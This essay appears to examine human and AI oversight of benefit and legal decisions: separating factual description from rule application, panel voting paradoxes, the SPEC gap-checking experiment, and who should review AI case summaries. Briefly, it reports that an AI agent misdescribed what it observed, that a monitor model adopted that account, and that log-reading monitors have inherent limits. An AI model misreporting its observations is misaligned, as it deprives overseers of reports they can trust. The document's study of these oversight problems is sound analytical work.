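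*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compares what models think people should get with what they think people are likely to get. That is a different contrast, but one of the paper's checks is useful here. When the researchers deleted the word "likely" from the factual question, the measured separation between the two kinds of answer fell from 0.51 to 0.06 for GPT-OSS 120B, and by between 0.16 and 0.28 for the Claude models and Qwen. The models had begun to answer a question about what happens as if it were about what ought to happen. An agency that uses a model to describe facts therefore has to make the factual task very explicit.

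Judging directly might not avoid harshness either. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), all the open-source models rated behaviour as more wrong than people did, though most of the closed models came close to the human ratings.

### When the verdict changes the facts

Balagopalan and colleagues contrast their result with older research. In experiments that began in the 1990s, Keith Holyoak, Dan Simon and others found that as people approach a verdict, their initially mixed views of the evidence become more extreme and support that verdict. Psychologists call this a *coherence effect*. It arises when people work through a lot of ambiguous evidence over time, as deciding a contested benefits claim generally involves, unlike glancing at a photo of a dog.

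An older jury study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan found that jurors were less likely to convict if, before deliberating, they had estimated how likely it was that the defendant committed the act. Asking the factual question separately made these jurors more lenient but made the labellers of meals and dogs harsher, so separating the questions can evidently change the verdict in either direction.

Coherence effects matter a great deal when a reviewer reads only the finished description. If the describer was leaning towards "ineligible", the description will tend to support that verdict and make it look well founded. Errors in the description and the verdict are also less likely to cancel out than independent errors, because a description that has shifted to fit a wrong verdict won't help the reviewer correct it.

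Even people who watch the same recording can disagree about what happened. In March 2001, police in Georgia caught Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. He refused to stop, and after a chase of about nine miles an officer, Timothy Scott, deliberately rammed his car, leaving him paralysed. Harris sued, and in *Scott v. Harris* (2007) eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that no reasonable jury could side with him, because the police video showed how dangerous his driving was. They put the video on the Court's website to "speak for itself". Justice John Paul Stevens also watched it and thought it supported Harris.

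Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans. Participants first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including Harris's speed and the officer's knowledge that ramming the car could kill him. About three-quarters agreed with the Court that the danger justified the ramming, but answers varied with participants' values. Weeks earlier, the researchers had measured how far each participant favoured a society with fixed ranks and roles ("hierarchs") or rejected one ("egalitarians"). The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 6.

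| Statement | Egalitarians | Hierarchs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 4.90 | 5.05 | 0.15 |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | 4.51 | 4.74 | 0.23 |
| The chase was not worth the danger to the public | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| The danger justified putting Harris's life at risk | 4.14 | 4.73 | 0.59 |

The two groups nearly agreed about how dangerous the driving was. They disagreed much more about whether the chase was worthwhile and the force justified, which are questions closer to the application step. This suggests that people with opposed values could accept much the same description and then argue about the verdict, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate the steps.

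The pattern is less clear for people who differ in several ways at once. Kahan and colleagues used their statistical model to predict the answers of a rich, conservative white man from Arizona and a liberal Black woman on a modest salary in Pennsylvania. The model predicted that 87% of people like him and 36% of people like her would agree that the ramming was justified. It predicted that 93% and 67%, respectively, would agree that Harris endangered the public. The second gap is about half as large as the first, but still considerable for something the Court thought anybody could see.

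Two features of the study limit what it can establish about description. All the participants watched the video as if they were jurors, so no group described the chase without a verdict in mind. Also, "great risk of death" is an estimate. Nobody asked the participants how many red lights Harris ran or whether he crossed the centre line, and they might have agreed on both.

In a later experiment, reported in *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed people the same video of a demonstration. Half of them believed the protesters were outside an abortion clinic, and the other half believed they were protesting against the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. People with the same outlook gave different answers about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, depending on which protest they thought they were watching. Sympathy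 for the cause affected the answers even though questions about obstruction are more specific than questions about danger.

### Inspecting steps that are not independent

Two steps are *independent* if how people do one does not affect how they do the other. The psychological evidence strongly suggests that description and judgment are not independent when the same person does both, and the labelling experiment suggests that just expecting a verdict can affect a description.

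However, the steps do not have to be independent for a reviewer to inspect them separately. Each step must leave a written result, and the reviewer must have something other than the verdict to compare it with. A tax inspector, for example, can check a deduction against a receipt even though the taxpayer kept the receipt in order to pay less tax.

Suppose the describer in the pay-cut case wants the worker to win and writes, "The employer cut only this worker's pay." A checker can use the payroll to find out whether that is true, whatever the describer's motive. But if the describer writes, "The employer imposed an unreasonable cut," no entry in the payroll could prove the sentence wrong. The checker would have to decide what counts as unreasonable, which is the job of the application step. Each sentence of a description can therefore be tested by asking whether something in the record could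 show that it is false before anybody decides the disputed legal question.

Inspection works less well against omissions. If the same describer left out the employer's heavy losses, the checker would have to identify which of the statute's factors are missing from the description and search the record for them. A checker who follows the list mechanically could still miss an unlisted factor, such as the safety report.

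### What the describer may know

Another reply to the objection is that a describer can know the rule without knowing which verdict anybody wants. In the pay-cut case, the describer would get the statutory questions but not the agency's first impression, a draft decision by another AI system, or a target for reducing payments.

*LabourCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents for questions about Bangladeshi labour law, uses an intake agent to list the parties, the facts, the issues, the relevant legal concepts and the facts that are missing. Its designers instruct this agent not to answer the legal question, cite a statute, judge who is right or predict the outcome. The agent still needs some grasp of the law to recognise which legal concepts are relevant. The instructions also cannot guarantee that it forms no view of the outcome.

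Describers who are not told which verdict is preferred face less pressure, but if they know the rule, they can often guess the result. For example, if only one worker took a large pay cut while the employer made a healthy profit, anyone can see that the cut looks unreasonable. An agency could give the wage records to one describer and the correspondence to another, so that neither sees the whole case. But it might then miss the connection between facts that matter only in combination, such as a safety report on Monday and a pay cut on Tuesday.

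People's descriptions can change even when they have no preferred verdict. Most of the labellers presumably had no stake in whether an invented apartment building admitted a particular dog, yet their answers still depended on whether they were judging a violation. Hiding the rule from describers doesn't solve this, because the labels that diverged from direct judgments came from people who never saw the codes. In the pay-cut case, it makes more sense to tell the describer that the test is "unreasonable", but hide any provisional verdict and not ask for a yes or no on whether the cut was unreasonable.

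### Leaving "unreasonable" open

The describer can report the underlying facts and leave the contested words to the step where the rule is applied, much as courts separate findings of fact from mixed questions of law and fact.

Some contested words are harder to notice. "The worker did not accept the new terms" includes a judgment, though it sounds like a plain fact. The worker left within a week of the cut taking effect, and may have worked several shifts at $25 an hour in that time. The describer should report the shifts and leave the application step to decide whether they amount to acceptance.

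A description on these lines might read as follows:

> The employer lowered this worker's hourly rate from $35 to $25. The payroll shows no other reductions that month. The employer gave "budget constraints" as the reason, and the file contains no accounts. The local rate for the job is $32 to $38. The worker emailed the manager about the cut on the day of the announcement, and the email is attached. The worker then worked four shifts at the new rate and quit on May 15.

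The description does not contain the words "unreasonable", "objected" or "accepted". A reviewer can check every sentence against the record, and two people who disagree about the verdict could both accept the description. It is still not neutral in any deep sense, because somebody chose these facts because of the Colorado rule, and a different rule would call for different ones.

Kilov and colleagues pointed out that loaded words help readers notice what matters, and plain wording loses that help. So whoever applies the rule needs the statute's questions at hand and must be able to send the description back if it leaves any of them unanswered.

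Separation fails when describers who don't know the rule label features yes or no and the verdict is deduced from their answers. The experiment with the four codes is direct evidence against this version, and McDowell's argument explains why replacing "unreasonable" with a formula would not help. A looser version still works, in which someone interprets the rule first and the describer works from the questions it raises. The describer reports checkable facts, and any doubt about them, without deciding whether the contested words apply. Whoever applies the rule can ask for more information. Each step influences the others, but a reviewer can still compare each one with something outside it.

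Even this version has a limit, because some evidence can't be paraphrased faithfully. Suppose the worker's email to the manager reads, in full, "Fine. I'll remember this." A describer who calls it an acceptance or an objection has already decided part of the case. "The worker replied to the announcement" avoids that judgment but leaves out what the person applying the rule needs to know. The describer should instead quote the email and let that person read it.

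## Where errors are caught: one check or two

Checking the description and the application separately takes more time than checking only the verdict, and an agency with a fixed budget has to take that time from other work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors each kind of check catches.

Afane and colleagues, who also supplied the pay-cut case, ran the most direct experiment. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law. In 56% of them they withheld one to four decisive facts, so the right answer was "inconclusive". They gave the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Each system also received the statutes, the regulations and Colorado's training guide for adjudicators.

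The systems got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right but averaged only 15% on the incomplete ones. They did worst when a case looked nearly complete. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM withheld a decision 7% of the time when one fact was missing, whereas GPT 5.2 withheld one 70% of the time when four were missing. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the worker. The prompt's request for a "clear determination" may have discouraged the systems from withholding a decision.

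### A checklist before the decision

The researchers then built SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), a procedure that makes a system look for gaps before it decides. A retrieval step copies the relevant passages from the legal materials word for word. Three agents running on Sonnet 4.5 then work in turn.

- The *requirements checklist* agent lists what the statute demands, what the guide tells adjudicators to consider and any principles from case law. Its instructions forbid it to assess the case.
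- The *fact verification* agent marks each item as satisfied, quoting the passage that satisfies it, or as unaddressed. It also judges whether an unaddressed item could affect the outcome.
- The *supervisory review* agent rechecks these marks. It can reject a "satisfied" that the facts don't support, and it can decide that a supposed gap is harmless or that the missing fact follows from the stated ones.

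If the supervisor finds no critical gap, the system decides the case. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts. In the pay-cut case, the verifier would mark the worker's objection and the employer's finances as unaddressed, and the supervisor would have to agree that these gaps are critical. The agents may not treat silence as proof that something didn't happen, and they must count a decisive conflict between the worker's and the employer's accounts as a gap.

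SPEC was right in 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones. The researchers also tested versions with parts merged or simplified. The table compares these with Sonnet 4.5 without SPEC.

| Version | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Detailed instructions, including when to hold back | 90% | 44% |
| SPEC with one agent doing all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
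| SPEC with checklist and verification merged | 85% | 73% |
| SPEC with verification and supervision merged | 85% | 70% |
| SPEC with fixed prompts | 86% | 83% |
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |

Most of the improvement on incomplete cases did not require separate agents. Detailed instructions raised accuracy from 8% to 44%, and a single agent that followed SPEC's steps reached 75% (78% over all 250 cases). Dividing the jobs among three agents added another 14 points.

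Afane and colleagues consider the supervisor the most critical part, because accuracy on incomplete cases fell furthest, to 70%, when there was no separate supervisor. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because a single agent did better on incomplete cases than either version with two agents, and the difference between 70% and 75% is about seven cases. The difference between one agent and three is about 20 cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore supports dividing the work fully over not dividing it, but it gives no reason to expect a partial division to help.

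Three agents also use more computing power than one. That alone probably doesn't explain the result, because five other techniques that add reasoning steps or extra attempts got only 49% to 64% of the incomplete cases right. The lowest score came from having several copies of a model debate the answer. But all five techniques ran on GPT 5.2, so the comparison isn't exact.

The experiment tests only part of what an overseer would want to know. SPEC treats every uncontradicted statement in a case as true, so the results cover omitted facts but not invented ones. A system also scored a point for answering "inconclusive" whether or not it named the right missing fact. Finally, SPEC is a way of making a decision, while an overseer usually reviews a decision someone else has made.

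The gaps were also artificial, because Afane and colleagues made them by deleting facts from complete cases. Real files contain vague answers and facts whose relevance is disputed. All the questions came from one state's law, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Afane and colleagues have released the questions and the code, so others can repeat the test on current models. They can't use the same legal materials, though, because Colorado's training guide is confidential.

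### The cost of holding back

Telling a model to hold back can make it hold back too often. Detailed instructions raised GPT 5.2's accuracy on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on complete cases from 85% to 68%, because it started asking for more facts in cases that were ready to decide. Gemini 3 gained 50 points on incomplete cases and lost only two on complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both, though it still decided more than half of the incomplete cases. The most cautious configuration used GPT 5.2 with a technique that explores several lines of reasoning, plus instructions to look for gaps. It got 96% of the incomplete cases right but only 53% of the complete ones.

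Which system is best therefore depends on how many real cases are incomplete. If s is that share, overall accuracy is

s × (accuracy on incomplete cases) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on complete cases).

Colorado adjudicators asked for more information in 87% of claims. Afane and colleagues infer from this that SPEC's advantage is probably even greater in practice than in their test, which is right for most of the alternatives but not all. With s at 87%, GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would score about 87%, and SPEC's lead over it would shrink from nine points to two. The very cautious configuration would score 90% and beat SPEC, despite failing to decide almost half of the complete cases.

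The 87% is also only a rough guide to s. An adjudicator may ask a question whose answer turns out not to matter, and an incomplete claim may become complete a few days later.

Accuracy scores like these also treat a needless question and a premature denial as equally bad. Let w be the chance that deciding now would produce a wrong verdict, W the cost of a wrong verdict, D the cost of asking and waiting, and r the chance that the answer would prevent the mistake. Asking is worthwhile when

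r × w × W > D.

If a wrong verdict is five times as bad as the delay and the answer is certain to settle the matter, the agency should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%. If the question has only an even chance of being the right one, the threshold doubles to 40%. Afane and colleagues cite QuestBench, a test that uses logic and mathematics problems with a missing piece. Models that could solve the complete problems chose the right clarifying question only 40% to 50% of the time.

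Better tools for finding gaps don't necessarily make people ask more often. In the Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, adjudicators worked some weeks with the question-drafting tool and others without it. They followed up equally often either way, although their questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it.

### A thousand cases

SPEC shows that a system can get better at noticing gaps, but it doesn't show what an overseer loses by dividing a fixed amount of effort. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases. In 100 of them, the description contains an error. In 45 of the other 900, the system misapplies the rule and reaches the wrong verdict.

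Suppose a reviewer sees only the description and the verdict. They spend all their time checking whether the verdict follows from the description, so they catch 80% of the application errors. They catch no description errors, because they have nothing to compare the description with. If they also see the record and spend part of their time checking descriptions against it, they catch 60% of the description errors but only 50% of the application errors.

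| | Check of the verdict only | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Description errors caught, out of 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Application errors caught, out of 45 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Total | 36 | 82.5 |

Separate checks catch more than twice as many errors, but many of the description errors may be harmless. Let m now be the share of description errors that are material. Separate checks then correct 60m + 22.5 wrong verdicts and the single check corrects 36. Separate checks come out ahead if

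m > 13.5 / 60 = 22.5%.

An agency can estimate m by correcting a sample of descriptions and deciding those cases again.

The catch rates and the numbers of errors are inventions, and the answer is sensitive to them. More generally, suppose there are D description errors and A application errors. A single check catches a share d₁ of the description errors and a₁ of the application errors, and separate checks catch d₂ and a₂. If separate checks are better at finding description errors, they correct more verdicts when

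m > A(a₁ − a₂) / (D(d₂ − d₁)).

Some descriptions contradict themselves, so a reviewer might notice a few errors without opening the record. If the single check caught 20% of the description errors that way, m, the share of description errors that are material, would have to exceed about 34% for separate checks to do better. If there were only 20 description errors instead of 100, separate checks would catch 12 of them but miss 13.5 application errors that the single check would have caught, so they would do worse even if every description error were material.

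The example has left out cases with both kinds of error. If the system misapplies the rule equally often when the description is faulty, five of those 100 cases also contain an application error. Where the description error is material and only two verdicts are possible, the two errors cancel out and the verdict is right. A reviewer who corrects only one of them makes the verdict wrong. In the pay-cut case with the omitted email, a reviewer who corrects the system's reading of "objected" but never sees the email will take away a benefit the worker deserves.

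The single check does this in 80% of the cases where two mistakes cancel out, because it catches 80% of application errors and never corrects a description. Separate checks do it whenever they catch one mistake and miss the other, which at these rates happens half the time:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Net of the verdicts that each method spoils, separate checks improve 25 + 52m verdicts and the single check improves 40 − 8m. Separate checks now do better if m exceeds 25%. The threshold rises slightly, even though separate checks spoil fewer verdicts, because most of the five extra application errors occur alongside harmless description errors and the single check is better at catching those.

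### Reviewing the file or reopening the case

Auditors in five American states made a related comparison on real cases in 1997 and 1998. They reviewed about 1,800 denials of unemployment benefits both from the file and through a new investigation, in which they could interview the worker and contact other people. The file review used an earlier version of the Department of Labor's scoring system, which already gave separate marks for fact-finding and for law and policy. *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project* (Woodbury and Vroman, 2000) compares the results of the two reviews.

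| Reason for denial | Wrong denials that passed the file review | Wrong denials that failed it | Correct denials that passed | Correct denials that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the job ended | 27 | 54 | 603 | 218 |
| Other grounds, such as not being available for work | 65 | 78 | 607 | 145 |

The file review passed a third of the wrong denials in one group and 45% in the other, although it marked facts and law separately. In many of these cases, the agency had followed its procedures and still couldn't have discovered the problem. Such cases made up 35% of the wrong denials about job loss that passed the file review, but only 11% of those that failed it. Marking fact-finding separately does little good if the reviewer has only the file, because a worker's unrecorded protest is missing from the file as well as from the description. The 60% catch rate in the thousand-case example therefore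 depends on the reviewer being able to check the description against another source, and when the evidence is missing from the file, the reviewer has to ask somebody.

But a new interview isn't always necessary. The investigators found 45% of the errors about job loss, and 63% of the others, in the agency's own records. In most of the wrong denials, the agency had acted wrongly on an issue it had identified, overlooked an issue evident in its documents, or failed to follow its procedures. Woodbury and Vroman contradict themselves on whether the file review overstates or understates problems with information, but their figures on undetectable errors suggest it understates them.

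The table also shows roughly how often faults in a decision change the verdict. Of the denials that failed the file review, 20% of those about job loss were wrong, compared with 35% of the others. These rates fall on either side of the 22.5% threshold, so separate checks might have been worthwhile for one group but not the other. The comparison is loose, because a denial could fail the review for a legal error as well as a factual one, and the figures don't cover workers who wrongly received benefits.

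Woodbury and Vroman tried to adjust the cheaper file review so that it could replace the investigation. When they lowered its pass mark for denials about job loss, the share that failed fell to 14%, closer to the 9% that were actually wrong, but 63% of the wrong denials passed. They concluded that no adjustment to the scoring could replace a new investigation. When the Department of Labor audits denials, auditors now start from the existing file and then conduct new interviews, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from NELP, an American group that campaigns for workers' rights. NELP reports that between 9% and 19% of denials were improper over the previous ten years.

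### Three reviewers, two answers

When an agency asks several people or AI systems to review the same case, combining their answers element by element can produce a different verdict from counting their verdicts.

In the company where one AI agent may read confidential files and another may message the trading desk, suppose a message violates the policy only if the information was confidential and the message passed it on. Three reviewers examine one message.

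| | Was it confidential? | Did the message pass it on? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three reviewers think the information was confidential, and two think the message passed it on. The company finds a violation if they vote on each element but not if they vote on the verdict, even though each reviewer has reasoned correctly from their own view of the facts.

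The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts with several judges and named it the *doctrinal paradox*. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives an example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. One finds a contract and a breach, one finds a breach but no contract, and one finds a contract but no breach. A majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

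List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that this problem is an instance of a more general impossibility. No voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers on two elements and their combination if it must work for any set of consistent individual opinions, give every member equal weight and treat every question in the same way. Voting by element avoids this by treating the verdict differently from the elements, since the panel infers the verdict instead of voting on it. Voting on verdicts also gives a definite result, but may leave the panel without an agreed reason for it. For example, reviewers B and C both reject the violation, but each thinks the other's reason is wrong.

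In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither method is always better. They wanted judges who notice the paradox to discuss which method suits the case and then take a "metavote" on it. Relevant factors include how serious the consequences are, whether the issues are independent, and whether the result or the reasons matter more. An agency that reviews thousands of cases would do better to choose a method in advance. Otherwise, reviewers who already know how the votes fall can pick the method that gives the verdict they want.

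The US Department of Labor uses a stricter arrangement for its quality reviews. Two reviewers score a case without seeing each other's marks, then compare them element by element and try to settle any differences. If they can't, a third reviewer scores the case independently and all three discuss the disputed elements. The score becomes official once the same two reviewers agree on every element. In the confidential-information example, no two reviewers agree on both elements, so somebody would have to change their mind before the panel could reach a result.

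### Which vote is more accurate

When the verdict has a right answer, the two methods can be compared by how often they reach it. Suppose each of the three reviewers has a 70% chance of being right about each element, and no mistake makes any other more or less likely. The chance that a majority is right about one element is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are:

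0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If both elements of the violation hold, voting by element finds it only when the majority is right about both, which has a probability of

0.784² ≈ 0.61.

When the panel votes on verdicts, an individual reviewer finds the violation only if they are right about both elements themselves. The chance of that is 0.7² = 0.49. The chance that at least two of the three do so is

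0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.49.

If only one element holds, there is no violation. Voting by element still raises a false alarm when the majority is right about the element that holds and wrong about the other, with a probability of 0.784 × 0.216 ≈ 0.17. An individual reviewer makes the corresponding mistakes with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and at least two of the three do so with a probability of

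0.21³ + 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 ≈ 0.11.

The table gives the chance that the panel finds a violation in each situation.

| True situation | Voting by element | Voting on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both elements hold | 61% | 49% |
| One element holds | 17% | 11% |
| Neither holds | 5% | 2% |

Voting by element finds more real violations than voting on verdicts, but it also raises more false alarms. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that it can never find fewer violations. Anybody who votes for a violation accepts both elements, so a majority for the violation is also a majority for each element. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) therefore analyses the choice much as doctors assess a diagnostic test, by comparing correct detections with false alarms.

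Which method is better therefore depends partly on how common real violations are. Suppose that every innocent case is a near miss in which one element holds, and that a missed violation is as bad as a false alarm. Voting by element then gives more correct verdicts if violations make up more than 30% of the cases. If a false alarm is three times as bad, the threshold rises to about 56%. Violations might exceed 30% of cases at a company that investigates only messages its software has flagged, but almost certainly would not at one that reviews random messages.

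Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared voting on verdicts with voting by element more generally. Voting on verdicts can be more accurate when the panel is small, its members are not very reliable and the elements seldom hold. Most cases then contain no violation, and a reviewer can correctly find no violation for the wrong reason. In most other conditions, voting by element is more accurate.

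Larger panels can greatly widen the gap between voting on verdicts and voting on each element. A reviewer who is right about each element 70% of the time recognises a violation with two elements only 49% of the time. Because that is below half, adding more such reviewers makes a vote on verdicts worse at finding violations. A panel of 101 would find a real violation about 42% of the time by voting on verdicts, but would almost never miss one by voting on each element.

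Adding requirements has a similar effect. One of Afane and colleagues' cases, about a worker dismissed over drug use, involves five statutory requirements. If all five were met, three reviewers of the same reliability would find that they were 30% of the time by voting on each requirement and 8% of the time by voting on the verdict.

An overseer who wants to repair a system also needs the panel to be right for the right reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that voting by element is always at least as good at this as voting on verdicts. In the three-person example, voting by element gets both elements right 61% of the time, whatever the true situation, while the chance that at least two reviewers each get both right is 49%. When only one element holds, a vote on verdicts reaches the correct result 89% of the time, so in many of those cases the panel clears the agent even though most reviewers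 got at least one element wrong.

In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of their paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz show that voting by element can give different answers depending on how finely the panel divides the question. Suppose one reviewer thinks the pay cut was unreasonable because it singled out one worker, another thinks it was unreasonable because the employer was making a profit, and a third thinks it was reasonable. Neither reason has a majority, but two of the three consider the cut unreasonable. So before anybody votes, the agency has to decide, as part of interpreting the rule, whether the panel votes on "unreasonable" or on the reasons for it.

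Voting by element also lets reviewers vote tactically. A reviewer who thinks the information was confidential but wants to clear the agent might vote "not confidential" in case the others find that the message passed it on. Voting on verdicts removes that incentive but hides whether reviewers used the official criteria.

All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If each reviewer were either right about both elements or wrong about both, the two methods would always agree. If the reviewers all made the same mistakes, having three of them would not help either method much. Copies of one AI model are likely to share mistakes, and so are people who read the same summary. If that summary leaves out the worker's email of protest, all three reviewers may conclude that the worker never objected, and the vote will be unanimous under either method.

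## Who should review each step

Three reviewers who read the same faulty summary are little better than one, so an agency has to consider who its reviewers are as well as how many it has. Appeal courts defer to trial judges on the facts because trial judges were at the hearing, are experienced at judging facts, and do work that would be expensive to repeat. These reasons apply poorly to deferring to an AI system's description of a case.

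### What an AI describer can claim

A trial judge hears a witness's tone of voice, which mattered in *Anderson*. A language model that summarises the pay-cut file has only the claim form, the employer's reply and the payroll, and a reviewer can read the same documents. When the record still contains everything the model had, the model's position is no reason to prefer its account. The reviewer can also run the model again on the same file, perhaps with one document removed, to see whether the description changes, which an appeal court cannot do with a trial judge.

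An agency can measure how well a model describes cases by comparing its summaries with the records, as Anthropic did. It therefore doesn't have to presume skill from experience, even though a model may summarise more files in a day than a judge hears cases in a career. The result applies only to the version and the kind of file tested, so an agency that replaces its model has to test again.

Justice White also thought it was too much to require parties who had persuaded one judge to persuade three more. But a benefits claimant whose file was summarised by a model has not yet persuaded anyone, and may not know that the summary exists.

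The remaining issue is cost, since an agency that has someone reread every file in full saves little by summarising it. Cost is a reason to open fewer files, but it is not a reason to believe the description once a reviewer has opened one. Suppose that, according to a description, only this worker took a pay cut, but a reviewer finds in the payroll that three colleagues took the same cut. The reviewer has already done the check, so the agency would gain nothing by asking whether the reviewer is firmly convinced of a mistake. The agency should limit how many files it checks, but readily correct any errors it finds. If the evidence permits two readings, the reviewer can put both in the description and leave the choice to whoever applies the rule.

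### When the agent saw what the log did not keep

The argument is different if the AI system had evidence that no longer exists. An agent might telephone the employer and save only a note of the call, or read a web page that changes an hour later. On a voice call, the agent could hear the manager hesitate, while the reviewer has only one line of text, so the agent's position is similar to the trial judge's.

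Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, show why extra reviewers may not help here. Like Janssen, they consider two histories that leave the same record but call for different answers. They add that any number of monitors reading only that record will face the same ambiguity. In their example, an invented citation in an academic paper can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature will tell them apart. Their proposition means that such monitors can't be right in every case, but they may still be right in most.

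The agent's note may therefore be the best evidence available. But an agent can misdescribe what it observes, as Claude Mythos 5 did, so a reviewer should treat the note as a witness's testimony. The reviewer can accept a reported observation, such as "The manager said sales were down", unless other evidence contradicts it. "The employer could not afford the old wage" is an inference, so the reviewer should decide independently whether it is true.

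If a company's agents get the benefit of the doubt whenever evidence is missing, the company also has a reason to save less of it. Saving the recording or the web page is the better remedy, because the reviewer then has the same evidence the agent had.

Where nobody can save the evidence, somebody has to check while it exists. Li and colleagues calculate how far apart such checks can be. Suppose each step of a task is correct with a probability of at least p, provided the earlier steps were correct. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with a probability of at least p^L. To keep that figure at or above a target τ, the longest permissible stretch is

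L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With their illustrative values of 0.95 for p and 0.5 for τ, a check is due every 13 steps. An agency would hardly accept even odds of an error between checks, and raising the target to 0.9 shortens the stretch to two steps. At that rate, live checking would cost far more than saving the evidence.

### Four reviewers for the description

Li and colleagues advise designers to ask what outside information a judgment needs before asking who should make it. This question is a good way to compare reviewers of a description, because each knows something the others don't.

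*The person affected* may remember the protest in the car park that nobody wrote down, which no other reviewer can supply except perhaps the manager who heard it. But the worker wants the benefit, and will be quicker to correct errors that hurt the claim than errors that help it. The employer has the opposite interest, so showing the description to both catches more errors than showing it to only one. Neither is likely to notice every gap that matters legally. The worker may not know that colleagues' pay is relevant, and cannot see the employer's accounts. Some people also lack the time, language skills or confidence to object, and asylum claimants may never see the summary. An agency should check a correction from either side before accepting it.

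*A domain expert* knows what a complete file looks like. Somebody who has worked in payroll would notice that a claim of budget trouble came without accounts, or that a local wage range looked too low. The expert usually has no stake in the individual claim, though one employed by the agency may share its outlook. Experts are also scarce. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests reserving them for borderline cases while operators watch individual outputs and developers study the system's behaviour over time. The paper proposes this division of work but does not test it. Under this arrangement, a summary that omits the decisive email can make a borderline case look easy, so the expert never gets it.

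A second model can read every page of every file and look for the source of each sentence. It has no personal stake in the claim. But it cannot recover facts missing from the record, and it may miss the same things as the first model, especially if both come from the same developer. It can also adopt the first model's account, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5. It would be sensible to give the second model the record and the questions the rule raises, have it list the relevant facts, and only then show it the first model's description.

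*The official who decides* can best see which facts the verdict needs, because applying the rule shows which ones are missing. The official can also refuse to decide until someone supplies them. But an official who reads only the description cannot see what it leaves out, and one with a long queue has a reason not to send cases back. An official who is already leaning towards a verdict is also prone to the coherence effect. An official who must sign the verdict but cannot open the file is in the position Gaube and colleagues warn about, where poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

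None of the four can do the whole review alone. The second model is the cheapest way to search the file, the parties can point out information that never reached the file, and the expert can check a sample that includes cases that seem easy. The official should be able to send a description back, but should not be its only reviewer.

### Who interprets the rule and who applies it

A reviewer who corrects a mistake about what "objected" means needs authority over every claim the mistake affects. A company that wrote its own ban on "lewd" posts can settle what it meant by the word. A legislature seldom clarifies a single word when asked, so agencies and courts interpret statutes.

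The body responsible for a rule knows its purpose and can see how a reading affects thousands of cases, but it also has its own interests. An agency short of money may prefer a reading that denies claims, and a company may prefer one that spares it bad publicity. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to reach their own view of what a statute means and not to defer to an agency's reading just because the text is ambiguous. Similarly, the body responsible for a rule that an AI system applies should publish its interpretation, and somebody independent should be able to overturn it. The model applying the rule should not settle its meaning case by case.

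Trained adjudicators are better suited to apply the rule than to be responsible for it. They have seen many pay cuts and can tell an ordinary reduction from a strange one. But they want to clear their caseload, and they may not notice that their office has become harsher than the one in the next city. The federal judges' results in the car accident experiment also suggest that training guarantees less than one might hope. Having two adjudicators decide some cases without seeing each other's answers would expose both problems.

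A representative panel of the public can contribute a range of views on what ordinary people consider reasonable, which neither the agency nor its adjudicators can provide. This matters for AI because the models that Patel and colleagues tested did not reflect every group's views equally. But a panel is slow, and its members may overlook the factors listed in the statute or divide according to their values, as viewers of the police chase did, so it is better suited to giving general guidance than to deciding individual cases. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project sought this kind of guidance by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. A benefits agency could ask a panel to discuss 20 hypothetical pay cuts, use the answers to write guidance where the law allows discretion, and have adjudicators apply it.

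### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator divides the review of its work between the parties and a human decision-maker. In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and courts rarely reopen the result over a mistake of fact. The association, a nonprofit that administers such cases, introduced the system in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes and has since extended it to commercial disputes. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, the association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

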